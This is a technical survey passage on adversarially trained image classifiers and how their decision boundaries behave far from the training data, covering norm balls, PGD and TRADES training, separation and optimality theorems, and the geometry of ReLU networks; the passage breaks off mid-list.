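# How classifiers trained to be robust within fixed norm balls behave on inputs far from their training data

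## What robustness within a norm ball requires, and what it leaves undecided

An image classifier takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list. Adversarial training fits a classifier so that its label stays the same when someone changes a training image by no more than a set distance in pixel values. Researchers developed it to defend against adversarial examples, which are images altered so little that people hardly notice, yet enough to make an ordinary neural network return the wrong label. Adversarial training remains one of the most effective defences, according to *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026).

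Training for robustness within a norm ball constrains the classifier near its training images. In use, the classifier also meets images far from all of them and still assigns each one a label from its list. The training doesn't directly determine where the decision boundaries lie in those distant regions or how far each known class extends, nor does it directly ensure that those placements are right.

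### Decision regions and norm balls

To a computer an image is a list of numbers. A picture in CIFAR-10, a much-used collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each. That makes 3,072 numbers, so the picture is a single point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. A neural network turns the point into a probability for each class, and the classifier returns the most probable one. Jeong and Shin (2020), in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, write this as

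$$f(x) = \arg\max_{k} F_k(x),$$

where $F_k(x)$ is the probability of class $k$ for the image $x$. All the points that receive one label make up that label's decision region, and the decision boundary is the surface where the label changes. The regions fill the space. Television static lies in some region, and so does a photograph of an object that is not on the list.

Papers in this field often use two measures of distance between images. The $\ell_2$ distance is the straight-line distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared differences at all 3,072 positions. The $\ell_\infty$ (l-infinity) distance is the largest difference at any single position. On a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing one value from 0 to 1 gives a distance of 1 under both measures. Shifting all 3,072 values by 0.031, a barely visible change, gives an $\ell_\infty$ distance of 0.031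 but an $\ell_2$ distance of about 1.7.

A norm ball is the set of all inputs within a given radius of a point:

$$\mathbb{B}(x, r) = \{x' : \|x' - x\| \le r\}.$$

A classifier $f$ is robust at $x$ with radius $r$ if $f(x') = f(x)$ for every $x'$ in the ball of radius $r$ around $x$. *Probing Predictions on OOD Images via Nearest Categories* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) uses this definition. The ball is round under $\ell_2$ and a cube under $\ell_\infty$.

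That definition does not depend on the true label. A classifier that labels every input "cat" is therefore robust at every point and for every radius, as Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) point out in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*. Such a classifier is useless, so robustness is worth having only together with accuracy.

Robustness within a norm ball is also hard to verify. Testing every point in a ball of 3,072 dimensions is impossible, so experimenters usually run an attack, which searches for a nearby input that changes the prediction. They record the distance to the closest such input the attack finds. This distance, the empirical robust radius, is an upper bound on the true distance to the decision boundary, because a better search might find a closer input.

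### How adversarial training works

Standard training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to make a loss small on the training images. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the loss at each image with the worst loss anywhere in a norm ball around it, in their case an $\ell_\infty$ ball:

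$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{x' \in \mathbb{B}(x,r)} L(\theta, x', y)\Big].$$

Here $y$ is the correct label, $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution that the training data come from, and $x'$ is the altered image. The inner maximization is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimization trains the network to withstand it.

No formula gives the inner maximum, so training approximates it by projected gradient descent. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues counted pixel values from 0 to 255 and set the radius at 8, which is 0.031 on the scale from 0 to 1. One training step goes like this:

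1. Start from a random point in the ball around the training image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and move every pixel value by 2 in whichever direction raises the loss.
3. Project back onto the ball: any value that now differs from the original by more than 8 returns to a difference of exactly 8.
4. Repeat the move and the projection until there have been seven rounds.
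5. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, at the perturbed image and with the original label, and update the weights to lower that loss.

In symbols, each round of the attack is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\mathbb{B}(x,r)}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right),$$

with $\Pi$ for the projection and $\alpha$ for the step size. The projection matters, because seven moves of 2 could otherwise carry a value 14 units.

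Adversarial training falls well short of making predictions constant in every ball. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues labelled 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, but only 45.8% after a 20-step attack perturbed them within the radius used in training. The term "robust classifier" therefore describes how a network was trained. Small networks trained against the strong attack did worse, converging to the useless solution described above, in which they predict one class for every input.

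TRADES is a variant that separates accuracy from constancy. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start from an identity. A classifier's error under attack equals its ordinary error plus its boundary error, the share of examples that it labels correctly but that lie within the radius of a decision boundary. TRADES has one term for each part. In the form that *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster adversarial training, gives for current practice, the loss is

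$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[L(f_\theta(x), y) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{x' \in \mathbb{B}(x,\epsilon)} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x')\big)\right],$$

where $f_\theta(x)$ now stands for the whole list of class probabilities, and $\epsilon$ is the radius. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another and is zero when they match.

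A TRADES step resembles the one above, with two changes. First, the attack, which usually runs for ten rounds, searches the ball for the point where the network's output differs most from its output on the clean image, without using the correct label. Second, the attack has to start slightly away from the clean image, because the divergence is at its minimum at the image itself and the gradient gives no direction, so Zhang and colleagues add a very small random perturbation first.

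The weight $1/\lambda$ sets how strongly training penalizes predictions that change under perturbation. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 5 on CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack rose from 26.5% to 50.6%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 91.3% to 81.7%. The conflict is starker in their toy example, where the inputs are the numbers from 0 to 1 and the true label alternates between consecutive intervals of width $\epsilon$. A classifier that is right everywhere has an error of 100% under perturbations of size $\epsilon$, because every point is within $\epsilon$ of a point with the other label. A classifier that always gives the same answer has an error of 50%, the lowest possible under attack.

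### What the training objective does not determine

Both losses depend on the network's output only inside the balls around the training images, so two networks that agree in every ball have the same loss, even if they disagree everywhere else. Other factors, such as the architecture, the starting weights and the course of the optimisation, must determine the predictions elsewhere. Similarly, when one fits a curve through a few points, its shape between them depends on the family of curves used.

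Nearly all possible inputs lie outside the balls around the training images, including typical test images of known classes. To lie inside an $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 0.031, a picture has to match the training image at the centre to within 0.031 at all 3,072 positions, and two different photographs almost never do. Adversarially trained networks still label most such test images correctly, so their behaviour outside the balls is not arbitrary, even though the loss did not specify it.

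Constraining a classifier inside the balls can still affect its behaviour outside them. In a drawing by Mądry and colleagues, a straight line separates two groups of points but cuts through the cubes around them, so a boundary that avoids the cubes has to bend. Adversarial training also changes which classes lie across the nearest boundaries, although neither its loss nor the standard loss has a term for which classes those should be. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) reports that adversarial training produces a more even mix of neighbouring classes around test images than standard training does, and that this mix follows similarity of meaning less closely.

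### Two kinds of unfamiliar input

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a source other than the training distribution. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) divides such inputs by whether the shift preserves the label.

Corrupted images usually stay recognizable, so they keep their label. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) built the standard collection for testing on them in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applying 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, at five levels of severity each. They score a classifier on its average accuracy over these corruptions, whereas adversarial robustness concerns the worst case within a small ball. Even mild corruption can move an image outside that ball without changing its label. For example, brightening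 every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.1 moves it more than three times the usual $\ell_\infty$ radius.

When an image belongs to a class with no training examples, none of the classifier's labels is correct. A classifier trained only to distinguish cats from dogs will label an airplane as one or the other. Experimenters usually test this by leaving a class out of training or by using images from a different dataset.

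Either kind of input still has a closest training image, and that image's label is called the input's nearest-neighbour label. This label is a natural reference point for robust classifiers because extending the ball constraint would produce it. If equal balls grew around all the training images until they met, each carrying its image's label, every point would end up with the label of its nearest training image. Yang and colleagues used this idea to define nearest category generalization (NCG) accuracy, the share of OOD inputs to which a network gives their nearest-neighbour label.

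### Three meanings of "correct"

Whether a boundary far from the data is in the right place depends on what "right" means, and the literature uses three standards.

One standard for judging a classifier's output is whether it matches the label of the nearest training example. This standard gives an answer for every input, and a computer can check it. But somebody has to choose the distance measure, and pixel distance is a poor guide to what a picture shows.

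Another standard is agreement with human judgement. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, formalise this judgement as a labelling oracle, a function that gives each input the label people would give it, or a "garbage class" when no label on the list fits. Their definition requires a classifier to match the oracle on every input that has a proper label, however unusual the input. It sets no requirement for inputs in the garbage class, and an ordinary classifier could not meet one because it cannot answer "none of these".

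Tramèr and colleagues also show how much pixel distance can differ from human judgement. In one of their examples, an $\ell_2$ change of 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same $\ell_2$ size leaves a picture of a goldfinch. They call a distance aligned with the oracle if images with the same human label are always closer to each other than to images with a different one. Under an aligned distance, the nearest-neighbour label would match the human label for every known class. But they prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier, so one can't expect to find one ready-made. Even an aligned distance would not help with an unseen class, because the nearest training example would belong to some other class.

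The remaining standard is refusal: when no known label fits, the classifier should abstain or at least report low confidence. In practice this takes a score and a threshold. A common score is the maximum softmax probability,

$$s(x) = \max_k F_k(x),$$

and the system rejects an input whose score is too low. It is the standard that seems most apt for unseen classes, but training on known classes gives a network no particular reason to meet it. A network that has learned only to tell trucks from cars, Li and colleagues argue, may confidently call a dog a truck if the dog happens to share some feature that separates the two vehicles. Low confidence means that the network can't decide between known labels, which is a different matter from the input belonging to none of them.

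Suppose a classifier trained on the handwritten digits 0 to 8 is shown a 9 whose nearest training image is a 4. If it answers "4" with 99% confidence, it agrees with the nearest training image but fails to refuse. If it answers "7" with 15% confidence, it disagrees with that image, but its low confidence counts as a refusal. Both labels are wrong by human judgement, because people see a 9. A foggy photograph of a cat creates a different conflict. People still see a cat, but the closest training image in pixel distance may be a grey ship. A detector that rejects the photograph as unfamiliar is right if its job is to flag unfamiliar inputs, but wrong if the system is supposed to label anything people can easily recognise.

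Experiments described as testing generalization far from the data therefore test different things. Holding out a class and measuring NCG accuracy tests agreement with the nearest example. So does training for constant predictions in sub-Voronoi regions, which contain the points closer to one training example than to any example with a different label. Accuracy on corrupted images tests agreement with human judgement, because the original label still holds. Studies in which people relabel altered images also test this, and can expose excessive invariance, where a prediction stays the same after the meaning of the image has changed. Detection benchmarks test refusal. Theory and direct measurements of decision regions can establish where a boundary lies, but judging that position to be a mistake requires one of these three standards. Experiments that later supply names or examples for new classes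 test whether those classes can be distinguished using the network's internal features, and a network can pass this test even if it previously assigned every image from those classes to an old label with high confidence.

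## Theory: why one radius for every example can leave boundaries in the wrong place

Adversarial training uses the same radius around every training example, but the distance between classes varies across the input space. Where two classes lie close together, a radius can fix the boundary exactly or be too large for any classifier to be robust around every example. Where they lie far apart, the same radius allows the boundary to lie anywhere in most of the gap. Three training points on a line show both effects.

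### Three points on a line

Suppose inputs are single numbers. Class A has examples at −2 and 10, and class B has one example at 0. A classifier that is robust with radius $r$ must return A for every input within $r$ of −2 or 10, and B for every input within $r$ of 0.

The two examples on the left are 2 apart, so the largest radius at which their balls don't overlap is 1. At that radius, the balls meet at −1, halfway between the examples, so the label has to change there.

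On the right, radius 1 constrains the boundary far less. The ball around 0 ends at 1 and the ball around 10 starts at 9, so the boundary can lie anywhere from 1 to 9. The nearest-neighbour label changes at the midpoint, 5. A classifier with its boundary at 3 labels every ball correctly, as does one with its boundary at 5. But the classifier with its boundary at 3 labels every input between 3 and 5 as A, although the nearest example is the B at 0. The point 4, for example, is 4 away from that B and 6 away from both A examples. The balls also allow more than one boundary on the right. The label could change three times between 1 and 9, and it could change again beyond 11 or below −3.

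A larger radius would narrow the range on the right, and a radius of 5 would fix that boundary at the midpoint. But any radius above 1 creates a contradiction on the left. At 1.5, the balls around −2 and 0 overlap between −1.5 and −0.5, so every input there needs both labels. Minimizing error under attack can then favor a classifier that mislabels an example. A classifier with boundaries at −1 and 5 labels all three examples correctly, but attacks of size 1.5 succeed against the examples at −2 and 0, so its error under attack is two thirds. A classifier that always answers A gets the example at 0 wrong but withstands every attack on the other two, so its error under attack is one third.

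Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, prove that the change can be this abrupt for whole distributions. They construct a distribution in which a gap separates the two classes, but any radius slightly above a threshold makes the most robust classifier disagree with the most accurate one on half of the data. Below such a threshold, the two classifiers agree closely. Both results measure disagreement by the share of data affected, so neither limits how much the classifiers can disagree outside the data's support, the set of inputs around which the distribution can produce examples.

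One remedy is to let the radius vary between examples. Chowdhury and Urner measure the distance from each example to the nearest example with a different label and set the radius to at most half that distance. Balls around examples with different labels then never overlap, because if two such examples are a distance $d$ apart, neither radius exceeds $d/2$.

In the three-point example the radii become 1, 1 and 5. The ball around 10 now starts at 5, but the ball around 0 still ends at 1 because the neighbour at −2 limits its radius in both directions. The right boundary can therefore lie anywhere from 1 to 5, and the classifier with its boundary at 3 still meets the robustness requirement. Only an asymmetric region around 0, such as the sub-Voronoi region from −1 to 5, can reach the midpoint between 0 and 10 without crossing the midpoint between −2 and 0.

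### The range of optimal classifiers

The same freedom exists when a full distribution replaces the three points. *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification* (2021) proves that, among suitably regular classifiers with the lowest possible error under attack, one gives a class the largest region and another gives it the smallest. For class A in the three-point example, at radius 1, the smallest region consists of its two balls, from −3 to −1 and from 9 to 11. The largest is everything outside the ball around 0. Minimizing error under attack therefore puts almost no limit on how far a known class extends into empty space.

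Frank (2024), in *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, derives a condition that explains why. Let $p_0$ and $p_1$ be the densities of two classes on a line, and let $\epsilon$ be the attack radius. If an optimal classifier changes from label 0 to label 1 at the point $a$, and the densities are continuous at the two points involved, then

$$p_1(a+\epsilon) = p_0(a-\epsilon).$$

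Moving the boundary $a$ slightly to the right exposes the class-1 examples at $a+\epsilon$ to attack and protects the class-0 examples at $a-\epsilon$. At an optimum, the gain and the loss are equal. This condition constrains the boundary only if there are data at a distance of $\epsilon$ from it. Elsewhere in a wide gap, the densities at both points are zero, so the condition reduces to $0=0$ and every position satisfies it.

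Labels can be undetermined even inside the support of the data. In one of Frank's examples, class 0 has density 1/5 from −1/4 to 1/4, class 1 has density 3/5 on either side out to −1 and 1, and the attack radius is 1/8. A classifier that labels both classes correctly has an error of 0.2 under attack, because examples of both classes lie near the two boundaries. Labelling everything 1 reduces the error to 0.1, the total share of class 0. But the classifier can then label any part of the stretch from −1/8 to 1/8 as 0 without changing this error, because attacks on class-1 examples can't reach past the edges of that stretch, and attacks on almost every class-0 example can still reach a point labelled 1.

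### A target that covers the empty space

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, argue against fixed radii with a picture much like the three points, in which two clusters of opposite classes are close together and a third cluster is far away. A radius large enough to protect the distant cluster makes the balls around the two close clusters overlap, which lowers accuracy, while a radius small enough to avoid this leaves the distant cluster with less protection than it could have.

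They replace the radius with a target classifier. The Bayes optimal classifier gives each input its most probable label, which maximizes accuracy, but the data determine it only on the support. Let $\mu^+$ be the part of the support where the label $+1$ is at least as probable as $-1$, let $\mu^-$ be the rest of the support, and let $\rho$ be the chosen distance. The neighbourhood-preserving Bayes optimal classifier is

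$$g(x) = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } \rho(x,\mu^+) \le \rho(x,\mu^-),\\ -1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

It agrees with the Bayes optimal classifier on the support and assigns every other point the label of the closest supported point. If the distribution consists of the three points, the classifier's boundaries are at −1 and 5. Chowdhury and Urner independently proposed almost the same thing, which they call the margin-canonical Bayes classifier.

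An example's robustness region contains all points closer to it than to the part of the support where its label is not the more probable one. Two theorems show that the target classifier keeps each example's label throughout its region without losing accuracy, and that no equally accurate classifier can have strictly larger regions around every example. The second property would still hold if the right-hand boundary moved from 5 to 7, giving the example at 0 more room and the example at 10 less, so it doesn't single out the midpoint. The boundary is at 5 because the definition builds in the nearest-neighbour standard.

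A learner sees only a finite sample, so Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri ask which methods approach the target as the sample grows. They shrink the regions by a factor $\kappa$ below 1:

$$V_x^{\kappa} = \{x' : \rho(x,x') < \kappa\,\rho(x', \text{other-class support})\}.$$

A method is neighbourhood consistent if, for every such $\kappa$, the share of examples that it labels correctly throughout their regions approaches the best possible accuracy. The regions for the three points show how much this requires:

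| $\kappa$ | Region of −2 (A) | Region of 0 (B) | Region of 10 (A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −4 to −1.33 | −0.67 to 2 | 6.67 to 20 |
| 0.9 | −20 to −1.05 | −0.95 to 4.74 | 5.26 to 100 |
| 0.99 | −200 to −1.01 | −0.99 to 4.97 | 5.03 to 1,000 |

Neighbourhood consistency therefore constrains inputs outside the support. As $\kappa$ approaches 1, it forces the right boundary towards 5. It also constrains some inputs beyond the outermost examples, but each region is bounded for any fixed $\kappa$. An input far enough away is almost equally distant from both classes, and the ratio of the two distances exceeds $\kappa$, so behaviour at very great distances needs separate analysis.

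### Which methods reach the target

The positive results concern two classical methods. A $k$-nearest-neighbour classifier takes a majority vote among the $k$ closest training examples. It is neighbourhood consistent if $k$ grows faster than the logarithm of the sample size $n$ but more slowly than $n$. For ordinary accuracy, $k$ can grow to infinity arbitrarily slowly.

The extra votes matter because robustness requires a correct label at every point of a region, so a single wrong label breaks it. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri prove this with inputs drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, where an input $x$ has label $+1$ with probability $x$. Just below 1/2, the correct label is $-1$, but $+1$ is almost as likely to appear. If $k$ grows no faster than $\log n$, that stretch contains so many separate groups of $k$ neighbours that, at least half the time, some group has a majority of $+1$. The classifier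 is then wrong on a tiny interval, which barely affects accuracy, but that interval lies inside the regions of a whole range of examples. This failure of robustness occurs within the support of the data.

A kernel classifier lets every training example vote with a weight $K(\text{distance}/h)$ that declines with distance. The bandwidth $h$ sets the scale of the decline. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri give four conditions that together are sufficient:

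1. $K$ decreases and has a finite integral over the input space.
2. The bandwidth shrinks to zero, but slowly enough that the number of examples within it still grows.
3. For every $c>1$, the ratio $K(cx)/K(x)$ tends to zero as $x$ grows, so the nearest examples eventually outweigh those even slightly farther away.
4. For every fixed $x$, $\frac{n}{\log n}K(x/h)$ tends to infinity, so examples at any given distance keep a substantial combined weight.

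Gaussian and exponential kernels can meet all four conditions, but the fourth is demanding. With a Gaussian kernel, the bandwidth has to shrink more slowly than $1/\sqrt{\ln n}$, which falls only from 0.38 to 0.27 as the sample grows from a thousand examples to a million. At ordinary sample sizes, results may be far from the ideal the theorem describes.

The three points also show what goes wrong without the third condition. Suppose each position has a third of the data, and weight is inversely proportional to the square of the distance. At 4.5, the examples at 0 have weight $1/4.5^2 = 0.049$. The two groups of A examples, at distances 6.5 and 5.5, have a combined weight of $0.024+0.033=0.057$, so the classifier predicts A although B is nearer. Shrinking the bandwidth doesn't help, because it scales all three weights by almost the same factor. The classifier labels all three positions correctly,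 but the boundary stays near 4.2 however much data is added. With an exponential kernel, the nearest group eventually outweighs the others, and the boundary moves to 5.

In a simulation, Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri compared an exponential kernel with a polynomial one on overlaid circles whose labels were wrong 20% of the time, so the best possible accuracy was 0.8. With the exponential kernel, accuracy throughout the regions approached 0.8 at all three values of $\kappa$ they tested (0.1, 0.3 and 0.5). With the polynomial kernel, ordinary accuracy was also good, but accuracy throughout the regions didn't converge and was worse for larger $\kappa$. They used only three trials of 20 test points each, which is enough to illustrate the theorem but not to measure the size of the effect.

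Some histogram classifiers fail for a simpler reason. A histogram classifier divides the space into cells, splits the crowded cells further, and labels each cell by majority vote of the examples in it. A cell outside the support never contains an example, so its vote is tied. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri's definition labels tied cells $-1$, even when they are much closer to the $+1$ class. Such a classifier can reach the best possible accuracy on the data and still always mislabel those cells.

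### Classes that are far apart

Real image classes can be far enough apart that balls of a commonly used radius around their examples don't overlap. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distances between classes in four image datasets in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. They call a distribution $r$-separated if any two examples of different classes are at least $2r$ apart, which keeps balls of radius $r$ from overlapping. In CIFAR-10, the smallest $\ell_\infty$ distance between training images of different classes is 0.212, about seven times the usual radius of 0.031. In SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, it is 0.094 after they removed three duplicate or very noisy images out of 73,257.

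Balls of the usual radius around examples from different classes therefore don't overlap, and there is a gap even between the balls around the closest pair. Scaling the CIFAR-10 figures so that the closest pair is 2 apart, like the two examples on the left of the line, gives a radius of about 0.3 rather than 1. Even the left boundary could then lie anywhere from about −1.7 to −0.3. For these datasets, the danger is that the balls constrain the boundaries too little, rather than that they require conflicting labels for the same input.

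Separation also guarantees that a perfectly accurate classifier exists that is robust with radius $r$ throughout the distribution. The proof constructs it from distances. For each class $i$ with support $\mathcal{X}^{(i)}$, let

$$f_i(x) = \frac{1}{r}\,\mathrm{dist}(x,\mathcal{X}^{(i)}),$$

and return the class with the smallest $f_i$. At a supported point the value for its own class is 0 and every other value is at least 2. Moving the input by $r$ changes each value by at most 1, so the correct class can't fall behind.

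This classifier labels the whole space by the nearest class, with boundaries at −1 and 5 on the line, but the guarantee extends only a distance $r$ beyond the support. If we calculate class A's distance as if its right-hand example were at 6 instead of 10, and leave class B's distance unchanged, the right boundary moves to 3. The theorem's conclusions still hold, because the two classes' values still differ by at least 2 at all three real examples and change no faster than before.

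The theorem establishes only that such a classifier exists, and training may not find it. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* withstood attack on about 93% of its training images but only 43.5% of its test images. It largely met the robustness requirement within the training balls, yet its boundaries still lay close to many new images of the same classes, although the measured separation between classes left room to avoid this.

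### Boundaries that run through the data

Separation rules out overlapping classes, but in many classification problems the classes do overlap. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, study that case at a fixed attack radius. Their central quantity is the boundary susceptibility probability, the share of data within reach of a different prediction:

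$$B_r(f) = P\{\text{some } x' \text{ within } r \text{ of } X \text{ has } f(x') \neq f(X)\}.$$

Let $\mathcal{E}_0(f)$ be the ordinary error of a classifier $f$ minus the lowest possible ordinary error, and let $\mathcal{E}_r(f)$ be its error under attack minus that same minimum. Zhang, Peng and Yang prove that, for every classifier and distribution, $\mathcal{E}_r(f)$ is at most $\mathcal{E}_0(f) + B_r(f)$ and at least half that sum.

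A boundary adds to a classifier's susceptibility only through the data near it. On the line, with a radius just under 1, a classifier with its right-hand boundary at 3 and one with it at 5 both have a susceptibility of zero, so these bounds are the same for both.

The analysis then turns to the best error that any method can guarantee. In the simplest case the probability of label 1 is equally smooth in all $d$ directions, with smoothness $\beta$, and an exponent $\alpha$ describes how rare ambiguous inputs are. When $\alpha\beta<1$, the smallest worst-case excess error from $n$ examples is of the order

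$$n^{-\beta(1+\alpha)/(2\beta+d)} + r^{\beta(1+\alpha)/(\beta+1)}.$$

More data shrink the first term. The second term remains even when the distribution is fully known.

Boundaries can end up in the wrong place around small islands, regions where the more probable label changes briefly. A classifier can keep an island, leaving data near its edges open to attack, or erase it and mislabel the data inside. With $\beta=1$, on a line, keeping an island of width $h$ adds error of order $r$, and erasing it adds error of order $h^2$. Erasing therefore adds less error for islands narrower than about $\sqrt{r}$, up to constant factors. With a radius of 0.01, this width is about 0.1, so requiring robustness to small perturbations can remove features ten times larger than the perturbations.

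Accuracy and robustness can then require different boundaries. Zhang, Peng and Yang identify a range of radii in which a classifier with the best ordinary error rate can't also have the best rate under attack. In one of their cases, with $r=n^{-1/2}$, the best excess error under attack falls as $n^{-3/8}$, but only as $n^{-1/3}$ if the classifier must also have the best ordinary rate.

These rates don't apply to inputs outside the support, because the analysis assumes that the data fill the whole cube $[0,1]^d$ with a density bounded away from zero. Photographs don't fill the cube of possible pixel values, and images of an unseen class lie where the analysis assumes there is training data.

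### What a ball constraint permits

These results alone do not show that robust classifiers put distant boundaries in the wrong place. The balls at −2, 0 and 10 permit a boundary at 3, but they also permit a better one at 5. The learner's bias, meaning its tendency to produce some solutions rather than others that fit equally well, determines which boundary results.

In simple cases this bias leads to the midpoint even without norm balls. Drabik, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal-Norm Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Classification*, study which small networks classify numbers on a line with a margin using the smallest weights. Wherever the label changes between two neighbouring examples, the output of such a network runs in a straight line from $-1$ at one example to $+1$ at the other, so it crosses zero halfway between them. The theorem requires at least three label changes, and the three-point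 example has only two. But if we add a class B example at 14 and measure positions from 5, the theorem applies and puts the middle boundary at 5 in the original coordinates. This does constrain the classifier on inputs outside the support, since there are no data in the gap between neighbouring examples.

*Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) proves a related result for linear classifiers. When they are trained on perturbations within $\ell_\infty$ balls, gradient descent tends towards the direction with the largest robust margin. That direction fixes the boundary's orientation everywhere, so here too the learner's bias affects the boundary far beyond the balls.

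Training can take impractically long to reach the limit. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, trained a network of two neurons on just two examples, at −1 and 1. They prove that the boundary approaches the midpoint, but the distance between them shrinks only as $1/\ln t$ after $t$ steps. A standard initialization places the boundary at the midpoint, but any imbalance in the starting weights then drives it away, and it returns extremely slowly. In about 10% of successful runs, coming within 0.01 of the midpoint would require weights with a combined size of about 100, and the weights grow only logarithmically. Smorodinsky and colleagues also cite earlier proofs that, in other settings, the bias of gradient-based training leads to boundaries closer to the data than necessary.

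Changes to the learner also move boundaries in image networks. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* added dropout, which switches off random units during training, to TRADES on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under attack fell from 91% to 79% on training images but rose from 48.6% to 52.3% on test images. The network with dropout therefore met the robustness requirement on fewer training balls but had better boundaries around new images. Dropout brought no such gain for plain adversarial training.

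In *Probing Predictions on OOD Images via Nearest Categories*, Yang and colleagues give a two-dimensional example in which a network learns a poor boundary. One class lies between two clusters of the other, closer to the left one. A network trained with TRADES didn't extend the middle class far enough to the right, so it gave unseen points there the label of the right cluster, although the middle class was closer. On images, however, robust networks gave unseen classes their nearest neighbour's label more often than networks with standard training did. The norm balls were too small to explain this, and Yang and colleagues attribute it to the networks' inductive bias.

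## Theory: what networks do far from all training data

The learner's bias matters so much because norm balls cover almost none of the input space. Outside them, a network's architecture still limits how its scores can behave far from the training data, and training on ordinary images seems to produce some regularities too.

### How little the balls cover

Yang and colleagues trained robust CIFAR-10 networks with $\ell_2$ balls of radius 2 or more. They also measured the distance from each test image to the closest training image, which averaged 9.21. The volume of a ball in $n$ dimensions is proportional to the $n$th power of its radius, so a training ball of radius 2 fills only a minute share of a ball large enough to reach a typical test image:

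$$\left(\frac{2}{9.21}\right)^{3072} \approx 10^{-2037}.$$

With pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1, the usual $\ell_\infty$ ball around a CIFAR-10 image is a cube of radius 0.031. Its sides are 0.062 long, and it fills about $10^{-3710}$ of the space of possible pixel values. The balls around all 50,000 training images together fill less than $10^5$ times as much.

Most of that empty space matters little in practice, because a point drawn from it at random looks like television static. But typical test images also lie well outside the balls, 4.6 radii from the nearest training image.

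These ratios are extreme because the space has so many dimensions. Reducing a ball's radius by 1% removes about 3% of its volume in three dimensions. In 3,072 dimensions it removes all but a fraction $4 \times 10^{-14}$ of it, so nearly all of the ball's volume lies just below its surface.

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, apply the same geometry to decision regions. They assume that the inputs fill an $\ell_2$ ball of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions, and that the data stay far enough from its edge that no perturbation of size $\epsilon$ leaves it. Suppose a classifier has an error of at most $\delta$ under attacks of size $\epsilon$. Then for at least one class $k$, with decision region $A_k$, there is a set $S$ that contains at least $1-\delta$ of the class's examples and satisfies

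$$\mathrm{Vol}(S) \le \mathrm{Vol}(A_k)\,e^{-n\epsilon}.$$

If the classes are equally common, every class is concentrated in this way, but $\delta$ is multiplied by the number of classes and the bound uses the volume of the largest decision region.

The proof removes from $A_k$ every point within $\epsilon$ of its edge. Examples that withstand attack must lie in what remains. The balls of radius $\epsilon$ around the remaining points all fit inside $A_k$. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality, which gives a lower bound on the volume of a set thickened in this way, implies that the remaining part has at most $(1-\epsilon)^n$ of the original volume.

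For CIFAR-10, the space of pixel values fits inside a ball of radius 27.7 centred on uniform grey. Scaling that ball to radius 1 turns a perturbation of size 2 into $\epsilon \approx 0.072$, and $e^{-n\epsilon}$ is then about $10^{-96}$. Nearly all the volume of any decision region is therefore within distance 2 of another region or the edge of the domain, so a robust classifier can exist only because the data lie outside that volume.

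Concentration is necessary but not sufficient for a robust classifier to exist, since two classes could be concentrated on the same small set. Pal and colleagues prove that a robust classifier exists if the classes' sets are also sufficiently separated. Like the separation theorem in the previous section, this guarantee doesn't determine labels far from the data. The concentration theorem also implies little about the data if the classifier always gives the same answer. Its decision region is then the whole domain, so the bound only restates the assumption that the data stay away from the domain's edge.

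### Confidence along a ray

Many image networks are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output $\max(0,t)$ for an input $t$. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that such a network becomes almost certain of some known class along nearly every ray from the origin. The argument has four steps:

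1. Each ReLU is either on or off. While this pattern stays fixed, every class score is an affine function of the input, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant. The inputs that share a pattern form a convex piece with flat sides, and there are finitely many pieces.
2. Multiply an input $x$ by a growing factor $\alpha$, so that it moves outwards along a ray. A straight line can't leave a convex piece and return to it, so the ray eventually enters a piece that it never leaves.
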